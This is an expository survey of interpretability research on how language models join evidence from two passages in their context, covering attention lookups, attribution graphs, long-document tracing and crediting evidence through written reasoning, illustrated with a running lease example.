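In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer small enough to analyse completely, with three layers and one attention head in each. Every input contained five chains of two statements, such as A → B and B → C, followed by a query. If the query was A, the right answer was C. The researchers reshuffled the labels for every input so the model couldn't memorise answers. Skipping the feed-forward blocks made almost no difference, so the answers depended almost entirely on the attention heads.

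The trained model was almost always right. It found the answer in three steps:

1. In the first layer, the second item of each statement attends to the first item and copies it. B now carries a copy of A, and C carries a copy of B.
2. In the second layer, the query A attends to the item that carries a copy of A. This is B, and the query copies it.
3. In the third layer, the query uses its copy of B to find the item that carries a copy of B. This is C, the answer.

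The same steps in the lease might look like this:

| Layer | What would happen in the lease |
|---|---|
| 1 | "30 days" in D copies "arrears", and "14" in X copies "arrears" |
| 2 | "45 days" in the question attends to "30 days" in D and copies "arrears" |
| 3 | The question, which now carries "arrears", attends to "14" in X |

In the third step, the model ignores the "60" in N because no copy of "arrears" is stored there. A model that uses the everyday meaning of "arrears" could skip the second step, and its attention to X in the third step would look the same.

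The lease is harder than the toy task in that it requires comparing 45 days with 30, whereas the toy query only has to match an identical token. In a large model, each step probably takes several attention heads, and perhaps several layers.

The lookup handles one hop per layer, so a question with k hops needs k + 1 layers. Earlier theoretical work described a faster method, in which C uses its copy of B to look back at the first statement and pick up A. The query can then find C directly. The number of layers this method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of hops, but the small model didn't learn it. In the lease, this method would have "14" pick up the definition from section 1 before the model reaches the question. Cai and Cai's experiment, in which a later entry carried the content of an earlier one, suggests that larger models can do something similar. The faster method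 requires D to come before X. The three-step lookup should work in either order, though Guo and colleagues trained their model only on chains with the first statement first.

### What distractors do

Early in training, the small model could distinguish the ends of chains from the bridges, but not which end belonged to the query. A bridge appears twice in the input, once as the second item of a statement, which raised its logit, and once as the first item of another, which lowered it. These effects roughly cancelled out. An end appears only once, as a second item, so all five ends kept high logits and the model was right about one time in five. After about 800 training steps, the lookup formed and accuracy jumped to nearly 100%.

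To check whether the lookup caused the jump, Guo and colleagues simulated the lookup alone, with one adjustable number for the strength of each step. The simulation skipped the guessing stage but still improved abruptly.

They then tested Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, on sentences with the same structure. One template gives the genus of an invented species, then the family of that genus, and asks for the species' family. The model did well when the prompt contained only one such chain of facts. Adding a second, irrelevant chain halved the probability of the right answer on every topic they tried, leaving it about as probable as the end of the irrelevant chain. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B did better than Llama-2-7B when there were several irrelevant chains.

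After training on only 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each, Llama-2 usually answered correctly even with five chains in the prompt. Guo and colleagues conclude that it had switched from guessing to the three-step lookup. But they measured only output probabilities in the large models, and the faster method would also keep working as the number of chains grew. Their results establish the three-step lookup in the three-layer model and make it a reasonable hypothesis for Llama-2.

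### Finding the bridge in a larger model

There is now causal evidence for the second step in a model that people actually use. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Route*, studied Qwen3-4B with questions such as where the author of *Princeps Pastorum* died. The bridge is Pope John XXIII, whom the question describes but doesn't name. For each attention head, they measured how much of what it writes at a word of the question comes from mentions of a candidate e:

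share(t, e) = ‖Σ o(t, j) over the mentions of e‖ / ‖Σ o(t, j) over all tokens‖

As before, o(t, j) is what the head writes at token t after reading from token j. Of the model's 1,152 heads, the eight best at picking out the entity a question described were all in layers 18 to 22 of 36.

The researchers then replaced these heads' outputs with their averages and asked 304 two-hop questions. Each prompt contained both relevant passages and four distractors. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the bridge either described or named in the question:

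| Heads replaced | Bridge described | Bridge named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 62.5 |
| The eight heads, at every token | 19.7 | 53.6 |
| The eight heads, only at the words of the description | 27.0 | – |
| The eight heads, at as many other tokens | 37.2 | – |
| Eight random heads from the same layers | 36.1 to 38.1 | 59.5 to 61.2 |

The heads matter most when the model has to work out what the description refers to (the bridge), and most of their effect occurs at the words of the description. These results are consistent with a lookup that starts at the question, but they do not show how the model gets from the bridge to the answer.

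The result also shows why tracing methods that read attention only from the prompt's last token can miss a bridge. In three-hop questions, the second bridge was among the five highest-scoring candidates 85.3% of the time when Liu and colleagues used every word of the question, but only 52.3% when they used just the last token.

Another of their tests suggests that some of the joining happens earlier. They had the model process each passage without access to the others, then let the eight heads read from the results. The heads became much worse at identifying the bridge, and their mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.71 to 0.47 on a harder subset of the questions. A passage that precedes the question can't contain information from it, so the loss must come from something the passages gain by sharing a prompt. That could be information about one another, although the unusual way of running the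 model may also have disturbed the heads.

Researchers have found similar divisions of labour when a model recalls both facts from its weights. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) identifies heads that carry a bridge such as "Australia" towards the answer when the question asks for the capital of Rod Laver's country. In 100 cases examined in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), the heads that mainly restored the bridge tended to be in earlier layers than those that mainly restored the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues that a simple sequence of one hop after another is hard to reconcile with the model's behaviour on questions with more hops. These studies do not establish how a model joins two passages supplied in its prompt.

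### When the passages change places

If section 9 collects the definition as the model processes the lease, moving D after X should make the question harder. Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, using 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, each with up to 20 documents. They put the relevant documents in reasoning order (forward), reversed that order (backward), or left them in the dataset's arbitrary order.

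They also changed the attention mask, the rule that lets a token read only itself and earlier tokens. Under the new mask, every token in the supplied context can read every other, so X can draw on D wherever D is. A model has to be trained to use this mask, so the fair comparison is with the same training under the ordinary one. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Backward | Original order | Forward |
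|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 26.8 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 55.7 | 58.1 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with the new mask | 61.5 | 63.0 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no extra training | 36.9 | 36.4 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 61.4 | 63.5 | 64.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the new mask | 64.3 | 65.5 | 66.9 |

Without extra training, the order of the documents made little consistent difference. After training on MuSiQue, all eight models did best in the forward order and worst in the backward one, although the training documents were in no particular order. The new mask raised accuracy further and narrowed the gap between the two orders, as we would expect if the models had been joining some passages before they reached the question. But even with the ordinary mask, the gap was under four points for both models in the table, so they must often answer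 correctly without joining passages this early.

Models may also answer two-hop questions correctly without the first passage. Huang and colleagues removed that passage for two-hop questions whose first step Qwen2.5-7B couldn't answer from memory. Accuracy fell from 63.9% to 36.2% in the trained model, but only from 26.0% to 20.8% in the untrained one. On three-hop questions, the untrained model did no worse without the first passage. If only one document in the prompt mentions anyone's death, a model can say where the author died without identifying the author. Correct answers to two-hop questions are therefore weak evidence that a model joined two passages.

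The attention weights don't reveal the difference. Huang and colleagues averaged the attention from the answer's tokens to each document and found that it peaked higher when the answer was correct. The peak was usually on the last document in the chain, which contains the answer, but attention to that document didn't change when they removed the first one.

The peak still has some practical use. For each question, the researchers shuffled the documents 20 times and kept the answer from the order with the highest peak. This raised the untrained Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%, but required 20 runs per question. The highest peaks tended to occur when the document containing the answer was near the end of the prompt, so some of the gain may come from choosing orders that put it there.

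### Drawing the whole route

MechanisticProbe recovered a tree of statements from attention weights, but it didn't trace the computation that connected them. *Attribution graphs* are an attempt to trace that computation for a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built them for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025).

They began with the feed-forward blocks, whose individual neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. They trained a *transcoder* to imitate these blocks with millions of features, of which only a hundred or so are active at a typical token. Many of the features have a recognisable meaning, such as "the previous word was Aunt". Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer and all later ones:

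feature activations = f(W_enc · hidden state)

imitated output = Σ W_dec · feature activations, summed over this layer and all earlier ones

The function f sets weak activations to zero. Training minimises the difference between the real and imitated outputs, plus a penalty for having too many active features.

Replacing the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's errors on that prompt back in as fixed terms. They also freeze the attention weights at their values from the original run. The result reproduces the original output exactly, but only because of the error terms.

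The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible output tokens. An edge from one feature to another has the weight

edge = activation of the source × fixed weight between the two

With attention frozen, the input to each feature is simply the sum of its incoming edges. To measure a node's total influence on the answer, the researchers take the edges' absolute values and rescale them so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. They then multiply the edges along each path and add up the paths. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influences are

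B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose a graph for the lease gives the output "14" 60% of its input from "14" in X, 20% from a "tenant in arrears" feature at the question, and 20% from error terms. If the "tenant in arrears" feature gets half its input from D, then D's influence is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, compared with 0.60 for X. (These numbers are invented.)

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph to its most influential parts. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explanation. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens rather than from error terms or pruned nodes. In one example, the score was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 after pruning to 55 nodes, and 0.58 after pruning to 27. D has an influence of 0.10, so it could easily be pruned.

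The error terms cause a different problem. They have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one stops there. In a graph for a text about a telephone patent, only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt's tokens. In a graph for a malware request whose spelling was scrambled, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the model's refusal.

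Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by suppressing features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graphs predicted the measured effect fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonable one layer after a change but got much worse over many layers.

### Why a head attended to that passage

Freezing attention also leaves out why the model attended where it did, which is often the most important part of the explanation. For example, when a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Its attribution graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but doesn't show why the model attended to that name rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

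The lease is probably such a case. An edge from "14" in X to the answer would show where the number came from, but not why the model attended to X instead of N. If the "tenant in arrears" feature directed the model's attention to X, D contributed far more to the answer than its influence of 0.10 suggests. Suppressing features as Ameisen and colleagues did wouldn't reveal this either, because they kept attention frozen in those experiments too.

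Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap. They used the fact that a head's match score multiplies two hidden states together. If each hidden state is a sum of features, with fᵢ at the token that reads and gₖ at the token it reads from, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

s(t, j) = Σᵢ Σₖ fᵢ(t) · W_QK · gₖ(j)ᵀ / √d

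(The full sum also includes error and bias terms.) The largest terms show which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, so they know which heads to examine.

In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads matched features for an aunt's or uncle's name at both tokens. The researchers removed that feature from "Sally" only where these heads computed their match scores, and did not change what the heads could copy. Claude then continued with common names for aunts instead of "Sally". This is good evidence that the feature directed the model's attention.

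Sometimes the match itself combines two pieces of information. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Claude answers "Yes", and when asked whether it is red, "No". Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted and another set when it didn't. They had expected Claude to work out the banana's colour first and then compare. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads' match scores was enough to change the answer to "No". A graph with frozen attention would contain edges from "banana" in both cases, but it would not show why different heads carried them.

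For the lease, we would hope to find a large term that pairs "arrears" at the question with "arrears" at "14" in X. We could then follow the question's "arrears" feature back through the graph. If it came from D, the model used the definition. If it came only from the words "rent" and "unpaid", the model took the shortcut.

Tracing that feature back could still fail. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found that the heads attended to a "correct answer" feature on the right option, but error terms hid much of how the model computed that feature. Their method also doesn't directly explain how tokens compete for attention, and a high score for X explains little if N scores almost as high.

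*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) deals with this competition by working with the attention weight itself. Its method, ACC++, splits the hidden state into contributions from earlier components. It removes the most important contributions one by one until the head's attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold, then repeats the process for the heads that supplied them. It runs the model only once and needs no replacement model.

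For short sentences in which one person gives something to another, the average graph for Gemma-2-2B had 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 and 7,086 for the method's predecessor. But only 31% of the edges in Gemma had a description that passed a statistical test, compared with 63% in the older, smaller GPT-2. The graphs also changed with the wording of the sentence or the order of the names, so a graph for one question about the lease may not apply to a paraphrase of it.

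### Graphs for long documents

All these examples are at most a few sentences long. A lease of 10,000 tokens with 100 active features per token would have a million active features and about half a trillion possible pairs. At 100,000 tokens, the attention weights for one head take up 20 gigabytes, and Gemma-3-4B has 272 heads.

*Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) introduces Sparse Tracing, a technique whose memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of with its square. The technique divides the text into blocks of, for example, 32 tokens. For each block and each attention head, a search repeatedly halves the earlier text and keeps the more promising parts, until it has found roughly the k blocks with the highest match scores. The model then runs with all other attention links removed. The researchers look for the smallest k at which the model still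 produces the same first two tokens as it does with every link intact.

In needle tests with Gemma-3-1B on texts of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, the method removed 90% to 96% of the links but kept the link to the needle. But 4% of the links in a text of 20,000 tokens is still about 8 million pairs of tokens per head, which is far too many to read as a path.

Rosser and colleagues compared two versions of a 1,000-token test to isolate the route. The model found the needle with k = 6 and missed it with k = 3, so they subtracted the second set of links from the first. The remaining links suggested two routes from the needle to the answer, one through the blocks of text shortly after the needle and the other through the last few blocks. They make no causal claims about these routes, which also omit the feed-forward blocks.

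Needle tests need only one hop, and the method could fail on questions that need two. Suppose the model normally uses passage D, but pruning removes the links to it. The model might then use the everyday meaning of "arrears" and still produce "14 days". Because the output would match, the search would accept a set of links that omits a passage the model had used.

### Graphs of right and wrong answers

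Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (a different Guo), asked whether the shape of a graph reveals that an answer is wrong. They had Llama-3-8B answer multi-hop questions from retrieved passages and built attribution graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three datasets. They merged the features at each token, so each edge connects two tokens. Six features of the graphs differed:

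| Feature of the graph | What it measures | In correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Longest path | The most edges in a row that lead in one direction | Longer |
| Average degree | Edges per token | Higher |
| Density | Share of possible edges that exist | Higher |
| Disconnected triads | Share of three-token groups with no edges between them | Lower |
| Branching triads | Share of three-token groups in which two tokens feed the third | Higher |
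| Maximum PageRank | How far the most central token dominates the graph | Lower |

The six graph measures are not fully independent. In a graph with V tokens, the average degree is 2(V − 1) times the density, and a denser graph will usually have fewer disconnected triads. The model also wrote out its reasoning before each answer, so a longer path might partly reflect longer reasoning. Having equal numbers of right and wrong answers doesn't control for length.

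Correct answers also involved more activity in the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, while incorrect answers involved more in the early layers. Guo and colleagues suggest that wrong answers come from matching the question's surface wording with the passages. In another 667 questions, which had both supporting and distracting passages, more influence flowed among the question's tokens when the answer was correct. When the answer was incorrect, more influence flowed from the question to parts of the answer that matched the retrieved text. A model that answers "60 days" because N contains the word "notice" would fit this description.

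A classifier trained on the graphs identified wrong answers more accurately than asking the model whether it was right, by 11.53% on average. The researchers also adjusted the model's attention to try to improve its answers. In the early layers, they increased attention among the question's tokens by half and halved attention to the passages. In later layers, they strengthened the connection between the question and the words already generated. Together, these changes raised accuracy from 56.5% to 61.6%, but the researchers didn't compare them with other ways of adjusting attention.

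The classifier might show the landlord that an answer is doubtful, but not which clause to check. It also learned only to separate right answers from wrong ones, so it may not flag a right answer that the model reached without using D.

### More than one route

A model may use both routes at once, with D's content reaching the answer through section 9 and also directly through the question. An attribution graph can show parallel routes and add up their influence, but it can't show what would happen if one were missing. To change Claude's answer in the Aunt Sally example, Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3% and 10% of its heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they had to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that heads in later layers compensate for the change, as in *The Hydra Effect*.

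We could check for this by running the patching test with the 90-day lease three times, each time holding the rest of the lease at its original values. The first run replaces only the hidden states in section 9, the second only those in section 1, and the third replaces both. If the answer changes to "60 days" only in the third run, either route alone was enough to keep the answer at "14 days". A researcher who tried only the first two runs would conclude that the model didn't use the definition.

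## Following evidence through written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they can join D and X in that text instead of within their layers. For the lease question, such a model might write: "Section 1 defines arrears as rent unpaid for more than 30 days. The rent is 45 days late, so the tenant is in arrears. Section 9 allows 14 days' notice." It then answers "14 days".

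These notes appear to show in plain English how the model got from the lease to its answer. They also make that route harder to trace, because the model can copy "14" from its notes without going back to the lease.

### Reading the document one item at a time

The counting experiments in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* show what models read at each stage. The researchers scattered up to 20 short records through a long text and asked how many there were. The models either gave the total immediately or wrote notes first. In texts of 1,000 tokens, their median accuracy without notes was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Across all text lengths and record counts tested, writing notes raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

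The researchers then examined attention in Qwen3-8B and another small open model, Gemma-4-E4B. Certain heads spread their attention over many records when the models answered without notes, but when the models wrote notes, some heads attended mainly to the record the model was about to list. In one text with ten records, about 90% of the attention that one head gave to records went to the record about to be listed.

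To find out whether the models needed these heads, the researchers disabled them from a chosen point in the notes onwards (128 heads in Qwen and 6 in Gemma). As a control, they disabled random heads from the same layers. The table shows how much the failure rate rose, in percentage points:

| Model | Failure | Selected heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Listing the next record | 60 | 10 |
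| Gemma-4-E4B | Listing the next record | 80 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Final count | 100 | 36.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Final count | 100 | 56.7 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the selected heads fetch the next record. The effect on the final count is less specific to these heads, because disabling random heads also ruined many of the counts.

The researchers also tested what the models used when they gave the total. They kept the notes fixed and set the internal representations of either the records or the notes to zero. Without the records, Qwen's accuracy stayed at 97%. Without the notes, it fell to 1%. For Gemma, accuracy stayed at 70% without the records and fell to 15% without the notes. The models had therefore stopped using the document by the time they answered. Counting may be an extreme case, because a complete list of records contains all the information needed to answer.

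### How the notes absorb the credit

An attribution method that starts from the final answer will mostly trace it to the model's written notes. This is correct for direct effects, but it doesn't help a landlord who wants to know which clauses the model used.

In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP, a method that passes an answer's score backwards through the model's layers, to measure the problem. Qwen3-8B had to find several items in a long text. As its notes got longer, their share of the credit for the answer rose from about 80% to over 90%. The ranking of input tokens, which left out the notes, also got worse, with the share of known evidence in the top 10% falling from 26% to below 10%.

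The remedy is to ask which text produced the notes, and pass their credit back to it. Suppose three tokens share the credit for the answer "14": the "30" in D, the "14" in X, and the word "arrears" in the notes. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| | "30" in D | "14" in X | "arrears" in the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for the answer | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Credit for the note | 0.90 | 0.10 | |
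| Credit passed back | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 | |
| Final credit | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0 |

Before the note's credit is passed back, D looks irrelevant. Afterwards it ranks first.

FlashTrace, the method of Pan and colleagues, does this for every token in the document:

final credit = w₀ + ρ₀w₁ + ρ₀ρ₁w₂ + …

Here w₀ is the credit the document's tokens receive for the answer, and w₁ is the credit they receive for the notes that mattered to the answer. ρ₀ is the share of the answer's credit that goes to the notes, which is 0.80 in the example. Later terms go back further, but Pan and colleagues usually stop after w₁.

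Tracing every token of the notes separately would be slow, so FlashTrace treats them as one target. A head's total output from position j to all the target tokens t is

Σₜ o(t, j) = (Σₜ a(t, j)) · x(j) · W_OV

The method can therefore add up the attention weights first and do the expensive multiplication only once for each j. (When it traces the notes, it also weights each t by the credit that token received.) If Y is the sum of the target's vectors and Z is what one source contributed to it, the source's score is

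score = max(0, ‖Y‖ − ‖Y − Z‖)

where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's numbers. The score measures how much smaller the target would be without that source. For 5,000 generated tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, compared with over 38 minutes for the fastest alternative.

Treating the notes as one target is much faster but slightly less accurate than tracing every token separately. On multi-hop questions, it took 0.72 seconds and had a deletion score of 0.128, while tracing each token took 11.2 seconds and scored 0.116 (lower is better).

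FlashTrace's gains were largest when the model had to follow a value through a chain of variable assignments. For chains with four steps, its top 10% of tokens included about 76% of the evidence, compared with 25% for the next best method. For chains with ten steps, the lead was smaller (51% against 17%). When the model only had to retrieve two values stored under one key, a method that doesn't trace the notes did slightly better than FlashTrace (58% against 56%).

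Pan and colleagues say that their scores measure how much of a token's representation reaches the target, not the token's causal effect. Passing credit back makes this difference more important. D might be the source of "more than 30 days" in the notes, while the answer depends only on "the tenant is in arrears", which the model might have written without D because the rent was late. D would still receive credit through the notes, even though changing the definition would not change the answer.

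*Tokengeist* traces conversations message by message. On simulated conversations with AI agents, tracing through intermediate messages raised the share of true sources found from 18% to 87%. But it also raised the share from 39.8% to 76.5% when the scores measured only how similar the messages' text was. Much of the improvement may therefore come from breaking one long search into several short ones, rather than from information about the model's computation.

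### One step back or all of them

One step back isn't enough if some notes depend on other notes. Suppose the model first writes down the definition of arrears and then uses that note to write that the tenant is in arrears. The invented shares of credit are now:

- for the answer, 0.80 to the second note, 0.18 to X and 0.02 to D
- for the second note, 0.90 to the first note, 0.05 to X and 0.05 to D
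- for the first note, 0.95 to D and 0.05 to X

Passing the credit back step by step gives:

| Steps back | D | X | Left in the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0 |

A method that stops after one step would rank X well above D and leave most of the credit unexplained.

In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise existing methods for this reason. They studied models that reason about images. In one example, the evidence was an officer's cap, which influenced the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge" in the notes. Of the image's 176 patches, the cap ranked 164th by direct credit, 51st when they followed only the strongest path, and 2nd when they added up all the paths.

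Their method, VTRACE, first calculates the direct credit W(i, j) that each token i receives for each later token j. It then adds up the paths of every length:

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

This is the same algebra that gives a node's total influence in an attribution graph, with an added parameter γ that sets the weight of longer paths. Because credit only goes from later tokens to earlier ones, the sum has a finite number of terms.

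In tests that ranked image patches and words together, on six sets of visual reasoning questions, VTRACE's average deletion score was 18.0% lower and its insertion score 7.1% higher, both of which are improvements. Yuan and colleagues also changed how they calculated direct credit and balanced the scores for images and text, so the extra paths may account for only part of the gain. The example with the cap isn't a direct test of FlashTrace, which follows all the notes in proportion to their credit, not just the strongest path. FlashTrace's weakness is the number of steps. Nobody seems to have tested VTRACE on long text documents, where small errors in W could add up over a very large number of paths.

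Walker and Ewetz (2025) used all the paths slightly earlier, in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. They built a graph in which each piece of generated text receives influence from the prompt and from everything generated before it. Adding up the paths improved the faithfulness of existing methods by up to 40% on average. Pan and colleagues say this approach works with whole sentences and is too slow for long documents.

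### Dividing up a measured change

*DeltaTrace* avoids the question of how many steps to take. It treats the notes and the answer as a single response y, and measures how much the document raises the log-probability of the whole response:

F = Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt, earlier tokens of y)

The method calculates F once with the original document and once with every document token replaced by an end-of-text marker, keeping the response the same. It then divides the difference, ΔF, among the document's tokens.

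Ordinary gradients can't do this accurately, because they describe the effect of a tiny change and masking a whole document is a large one. DeltaTrace instead works backwards through the model and divides up the actual difference at each operation. Suppose an attention weight is 0.2 in the masked run and 0.6 in the original, and the value it multiplies is 1 in the masked run and 3 in the original. The product rises from 0.2 to 1.8, a difference of 1.6, which DeltaTrace divides as follows:

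share of the weight = change in weight × average value = 0.4 × 2 = 0.8

share of the value = change in value × average weight = 2 × 0.4 = 0.8

Using the slopes from the original run would give 0.4 × 3 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.4, which is too high. DeltaTrace's rule weights the two possible orders of the changes equally, as a Shapley value does.

The method repeats this kind of division until it reaches the vectors of the document's tokens. The tokens' scores add up exactly to ΔF, and a clause's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. A score is positive if the token made the response more probable and negative if it made the response less probable. N, for example, might get a negative score for raising the probability of "60 days" instead.

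Repeated clauses should cause less trouble than for leave-one-out, because masking the whole lease removes X and its copy together, so ΔF includes their joint effect. But even when the total is exact, the way it is divided may be wrong, since other rules could divide the same total differently.

On six needle tasks with Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace's top 10% of tokens contained 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points more of the annotated evidence than FlashTrace's. DeltaTrace's tokens contained 77.8% of the evidence and FlashTrace's 53.5% when the model had to find two values of one key, but only 13.6% and 7.7% when it had to look up eight keys. In a deletion test, DeltaTrace scored best of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. FlashTrace did better on the other three, which had two, four and eight keys, even though DeltaTrace found more of the annotated evidence in them.

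The test's 48 HotpotQA questions are closer to the lease, because they need two hops. A method succeeded if its highest-ranked sentences, up to 30% of the text, included every supporting fact. (IFR, short for information flow routes, traces contributions through the layers but doesn't go back through the notes.)

| Method | Successes with Qwen3-8B | Successes with Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 42 | – |
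| DeltaTrace | 41 | 46 |
| IFR | 41 | – |
| FlashTrace, three steps back | 36 | 28 |

On Qwen3-8B, two older methods did as well as DeltaTrace and better than FlashTrace. They also slightly outperformed FlashTrace on average when the model had to follow variables, although Pan and colleagues had found that FlashTrace did much better. The two tests differed in several ways; for example, *DeltaTrace* ranked only tokens from the passage and let the methods select up to 30% of them on longer chains. FlashTrace's advantage may depend on such choices.

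Qwen3.5-9B poses another problem because many of its layers use *linear attention*. Such a layer updates a fixed-size memory at every token instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones, so it has no ordinary attention weights for a researcher to read. DeltaTrace passes credit back through the memory updates, from the token that read the memory to the tokens that changed it. On this model, it recovered more annotated evidence than FlashTrace on all 11 annotated tasks. Its deletion scores were also better on 9 of 13 tasks by one measure and 12 of 13 by another.

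In the lease example, the scores depend on whether the method explains the whole response or only the answer. Suppose the notes include "Section 4 gives a period of 60 days, but section 9 applies to tenants in arrears." N makes this sentence more probable, so N could get a high positive score for the whole response even though the model rejected it. Explaining only "14 days" would avoid this, but the method could then miss X, like ContextCite, because the fixed notes already contain the number 14.

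### Which sentences change the answer

All these methods trace an answer to its evidence through the model's notes, but a model could also choose an answer first and then write notes to match. Researchers have studied this possibility mostly with mathematics, multiple-choice questions and puzzles. The closest test on documents is probably the one Xiang and colleagues ran for DocTrace. They hid the blocks cited in the model's written graph, but not the graph itself.

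Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the importance of each sentence in a model's notes by making the model continue without it. They generated 100 continuations from just before the sentence and 100 from just after it. From the first group, they kept only those in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning. They then compared the final answers using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

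KL(P, Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)

where P gives the probabilities of the answers without the sentence and Q gives them with it. The result is 0 if the sentence makes no difference.

Take a tenant whose rent is only 20 days late, so the correct notice period is 60 days. Suppose the model writes, "I should check how the lease defines arrears", and then answers "60 days" 90% of the time and "14 days" 10% of the time. Without that sentence, the figures are 40% and 60%. With natural logarithms, the sentence's importance is

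0.4 log(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.1) = 0.75

(The numbers are invented.) This sentence contains no evidence, but the method would identify it as important because it leads the model to the evidence.

Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences in a model's written reasoning tended to matter more when they set out a plan or expressed doubt than when they carried out a calculation. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits a number has. It leaned towards the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed converting the number to decimal in its thirteenth sentence, which led it to the right answer, 19. The study used one main model and 20 samples of written reasoning on ten difficult mathematics problems. The researchers acknowledge that a sentence can look unimportant if the model has more than one way to reach the answer.

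One can't reliably find the important sentences by reading a model's written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first sentence had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%. The researchers also asked other language models to pick out the sentences that mattered. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but far worse than the best score the measurements allowed. Training improved performance considerably when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. All of the questions were mathematical.

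### Deciding early and explaining later

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted models after every sentence of their notes and made them answer immediately. On average, Qwen3-4B's answer changed during the notes for only 32% of the questions, and the model wrote another 760 tokens after its last change. These are the results for each kind of task, ignoring changes that lasted only a few sentences:

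| Task | Questions on which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 1.2% |
| Multiple choice | 33.0% |
| Writing a search query | 37.0% |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | 76.5% |

The average is low largely because the model almost never changed its answer in the tool task. In mathematics, the notes usually did change the answer. None of the tasks required the model to answer from a supplied document, so it isn't clear which task a question about a lease would resemble. Like a mathematics problem, the lease question has a number as its answer, but the model can copy that number from the lease instead of calculating it.

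Even when a model gives an answer early, its later notes may still influence the final one. When Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model in their binary-digits problem, the important thirteenth sentence appeared to make no difference because the model hadn't yet carried out the conversion proposed there. A model can also use its notes to check an early answer and keep it, when different evidence would have led it to change the answer. With rent 45 days late, a model might answer "14 days" before writing anything, then check the definition and keep its answer. With rent 20 days late, the same check could change the answer to "60 days".

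### Through the notes or around them

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, tested whether information from the prompt reaches the answer through the notes or bypasses them. They used three criteria:

- **Sufficiency:** another model can predict the answer from the notes alone.
- **Completeness:** once the notes are available, the prompt adds little further information about the answer.
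- **Necessity:** changing the notes changes the answer.

To measure completeness, the researchers stopped the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt and calculated how much the answer's probabilities changed. To measure necessity, they stopped these tokens from attending to the notes. They also used gradients to calculate how much of the answer's sensitivity came from the prompt and how much from the notes.

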